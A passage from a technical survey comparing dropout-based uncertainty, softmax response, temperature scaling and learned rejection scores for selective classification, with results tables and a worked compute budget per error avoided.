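| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.004 s | 1.01 s | 80.06 | 79.07 | 80.08 |

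Softmax did better than the averaged passes on every dataset and better than vote entropy on all but one. With an older network based on GloVe word vectors, vote entropy was ahead on three of the five datasets, by less than 0.3 points each time.

The averaged passes trail by a suspiciously large margin on 20 Newsgroups. Averaging over last-layer masks should barely change the top probability, and the F1 scores without rejection were almost equal. The gap may therefore come more from the formula that turned the averaged probabilities into a ranking than from the passes themselves.

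Vote entropy has a different weakness, which is that it cannot rank texts on which all 50 passes choose the same class, because they all have an entropy of zero. On IMDb, rejecting more than 20% of the reviews by vote entropy left the F1 score at about 98%, while rejecting by softmax raised it to 99.4%.

Holm and colleagues say dropout takes at least ten times as long as softmax, and their timings give ratios from 12 to about 270. These ratios exaggerate the slowdown in a complete system, because the times apparently exclude BERT itself. BERT could not process 4,000 articles in anything close to 0.013 seconds on the graphics card they used. On Amazon, the 49 extra passes added less than 0.1 milliseconds per review. Computing the vote entropy took much longer, at 216 seconds for IMDb's 10,000 test reviews, but counting votes is trivial arithmetic, so the code was probably slow.

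Last-layer dropout brought almost no benefit here, though it required little extra computation. Holm and colleagues acknowledge that dropout in the whole network might do better. They also found dropout better calibrated than softmax when they added noise to BERT's output, and they suggest using dropout where accuracy is low. They did not report a rejection test on the noisy data.

### Rescaling the outputs of dropout passes

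Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with little compute. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference*, applied it before the softmax in each of 25 dropout passes, then averaged the results. They fitted the scaling constant on 5,000 validation images and kept the dropout rate at 0.2. They replaced the random masks with normally distributed noise of the same mean and variance.

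They divided predictive entropy by its maximum and compared the resulting value with the error rate. If the two matched, 20% of the answers with a value of 0.2 would be wrong. Averaged over classes, the mismatch on CIFAR-100 fell from 23.2% to 11.5% for one network and from 37.1% to 13.9% for another. It rose slightly on SVHN, where it was already low.

Making scaled entropy equal the error rate is a strange target. If a two-class system gives its answers an averaged probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but its scaled entropy is 0.47 and its error rate is 0.10. Laves and colleagues concede that entropy has no general reason to equal the error rate.

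They also tested rejection by lowering an entropy threshold. Lowering it had little effect at first without scaling, but with scaling the error fell almost in proportion to the threshold. They plotted error against the threshold rather than coverage, so the improvement could come entirely from a change in the size of the scores, which would not help identify any more errors.

However, scaling before averaging can change the ranking even with two classes. Suppose one input has log-odds of 1.5 on every pass, and another has log-odds of 8 on half the passes and 0 on the other half. Their averaged probabilities are 0.82 and 0.75. With a temperature of 4, these become 0.59 and 0.69, so the order reverses. A comparison at matched coverage is needed to test whether such reversals help.

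The paper includes the reviews from its rejection by a 2020 conference. One reviewer called the results trivial, arguing that temperature scaling improves nearly all classifiers and works on the output of any ensemble. Laves and colleagues mention tuning the dropout rate on the calibration data as another option.

### Replacing the passes

One forward pass can replace sampling when there are two classes and dropout is applied only before the last layer. The pass gives the mean of the log-odds and, from the squared weights and inputs, their variance. The probit formula then approximates the averaged probability from the mean and variance. For three units that each contribute 1 to the log-odds, at a dropout rate of 0.5, the formula gives 0.884, and the exact average over all masks is 0.886.

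Variance propagation extends this idea to deeper dropout by passing a mean and a variance from layer to layer. This takes roughly as much arithmetic as two passes. The method has to approximate the effect of each nonlinear unit, and simple versions ignore correlations between units.

With three or more classes, the average of the softmax over normally distributed outputs has no exact formula. Hobbhahn et al. (2022), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, approximate the softmax of these outputs with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities, and apply the method at ImageNet scale. This avoids sampling outputs, but that sampling already takes little compute when the early layers run only once.

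Distillation trains a model to predict the results of dropout passes without running them. *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength* (2021) describes a second model that uses the main network's activations from an ordinary pass to estimate the spread that dropout would produce. If the main network has no dropout, a temporary copy with dropout supplies the training targets. Such a model can save time, but it learns to reproduce dropout's spread along with any faults in its ranking.

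For video, *Defensive Perception* spreads the stochastic passes over time by running one per frame. Consecutive frames differ, so movement in the scene can add to the apparent disagreement between passes.

Jain, Shanmugam and Shenoy (2024), in *Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach*, train a second network that assigns a weight to each training example and later serves as the rejection score. Its training objective combines the classifier's loss on held-out data with the variance of dropout passes there. At prediction time it needs no repeated passes. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve, in percent, was higher than with ten dropout passes on all five datasets they tested:

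| Dataset | Softmax response | Dropout, ten passes | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs, American | 92.87 | 93.44 | 94.12 |
| Retinal photographs, Indian | 87.67 | 88.27 | 89.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.30 | 92.71 | 93.20 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 93.10 | 94.20 | 94.95 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 86.20 | 87.30 | 88.20 |

The weights also affect the classifier's training, so some of the improvement comes from a better classifier. In a further test on retinal photographs from another country, the learned score still beat dropout and softmax response when all three used the reweighted classifier.

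### A worked budget

In Jain and colleagues' results, dropout lowered the error rate on answered inputs by 1.1 percentage points, averaged over all coverages. If the same difference holds at 80% coverage, a service that sorts a million photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes would make 8,800 fewer errors in its 800,000 answers by using dropout. Running ten passes per photograph instead of one would add nine million passes, or about 1,020 for each error avoided.

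The other rows below use the same method. The ensemble and the second dropout estimate come from Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, and the row for the learned score assumes its network is as large as the classifier.

| System | Change in error rate | Errors avoided | Extra passes | Extra passes per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, ten passes (Jain and colleagues) | −1.1 points | 8,800 | 9 million | 1,020 |
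| Learned score (Jain and colleagues) | −2.0 points | 16,000 | 1 million | 63 |
| Ensemble of ten (Hofman and colleagues) | −0.8 points | 6,400 | 9 million | 1,410 |
| Dropout, 100 passes (Hofman and colleagues) | +0.6 points | none (4,800 more errors) | 99 million | – |

If a pass takes 5 milliseconds and an hour of processor time costs $2, the nine million passes in the first row take 12.5 hours and cost $25, or about 0.3 cents per error avoided. That would be cheap for nearly any application that rejects uncertain answers. Training adds to the cost, especially for the ensemble, and a system that has to respond within milliseconds may not have time for ten passes.

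The service could save computation by running the passes only on photographs whose softmax response lies near the threshold, since the passes would rarely move the others across it. If a fifth of the photographs qualify and all the benefit comes from them, the computation per error avoided falls to a fifth.

The two dropout rows have opposite signs, which matters far more than the compute each pass takes. Testing whether dropout helps a particular network requires labelled photographs. A benefit of 1.1 points would mean about 18 fewer errors with 2,000 photographs, but only about 2 fewer with 200, which is too few to distinguish from chance.
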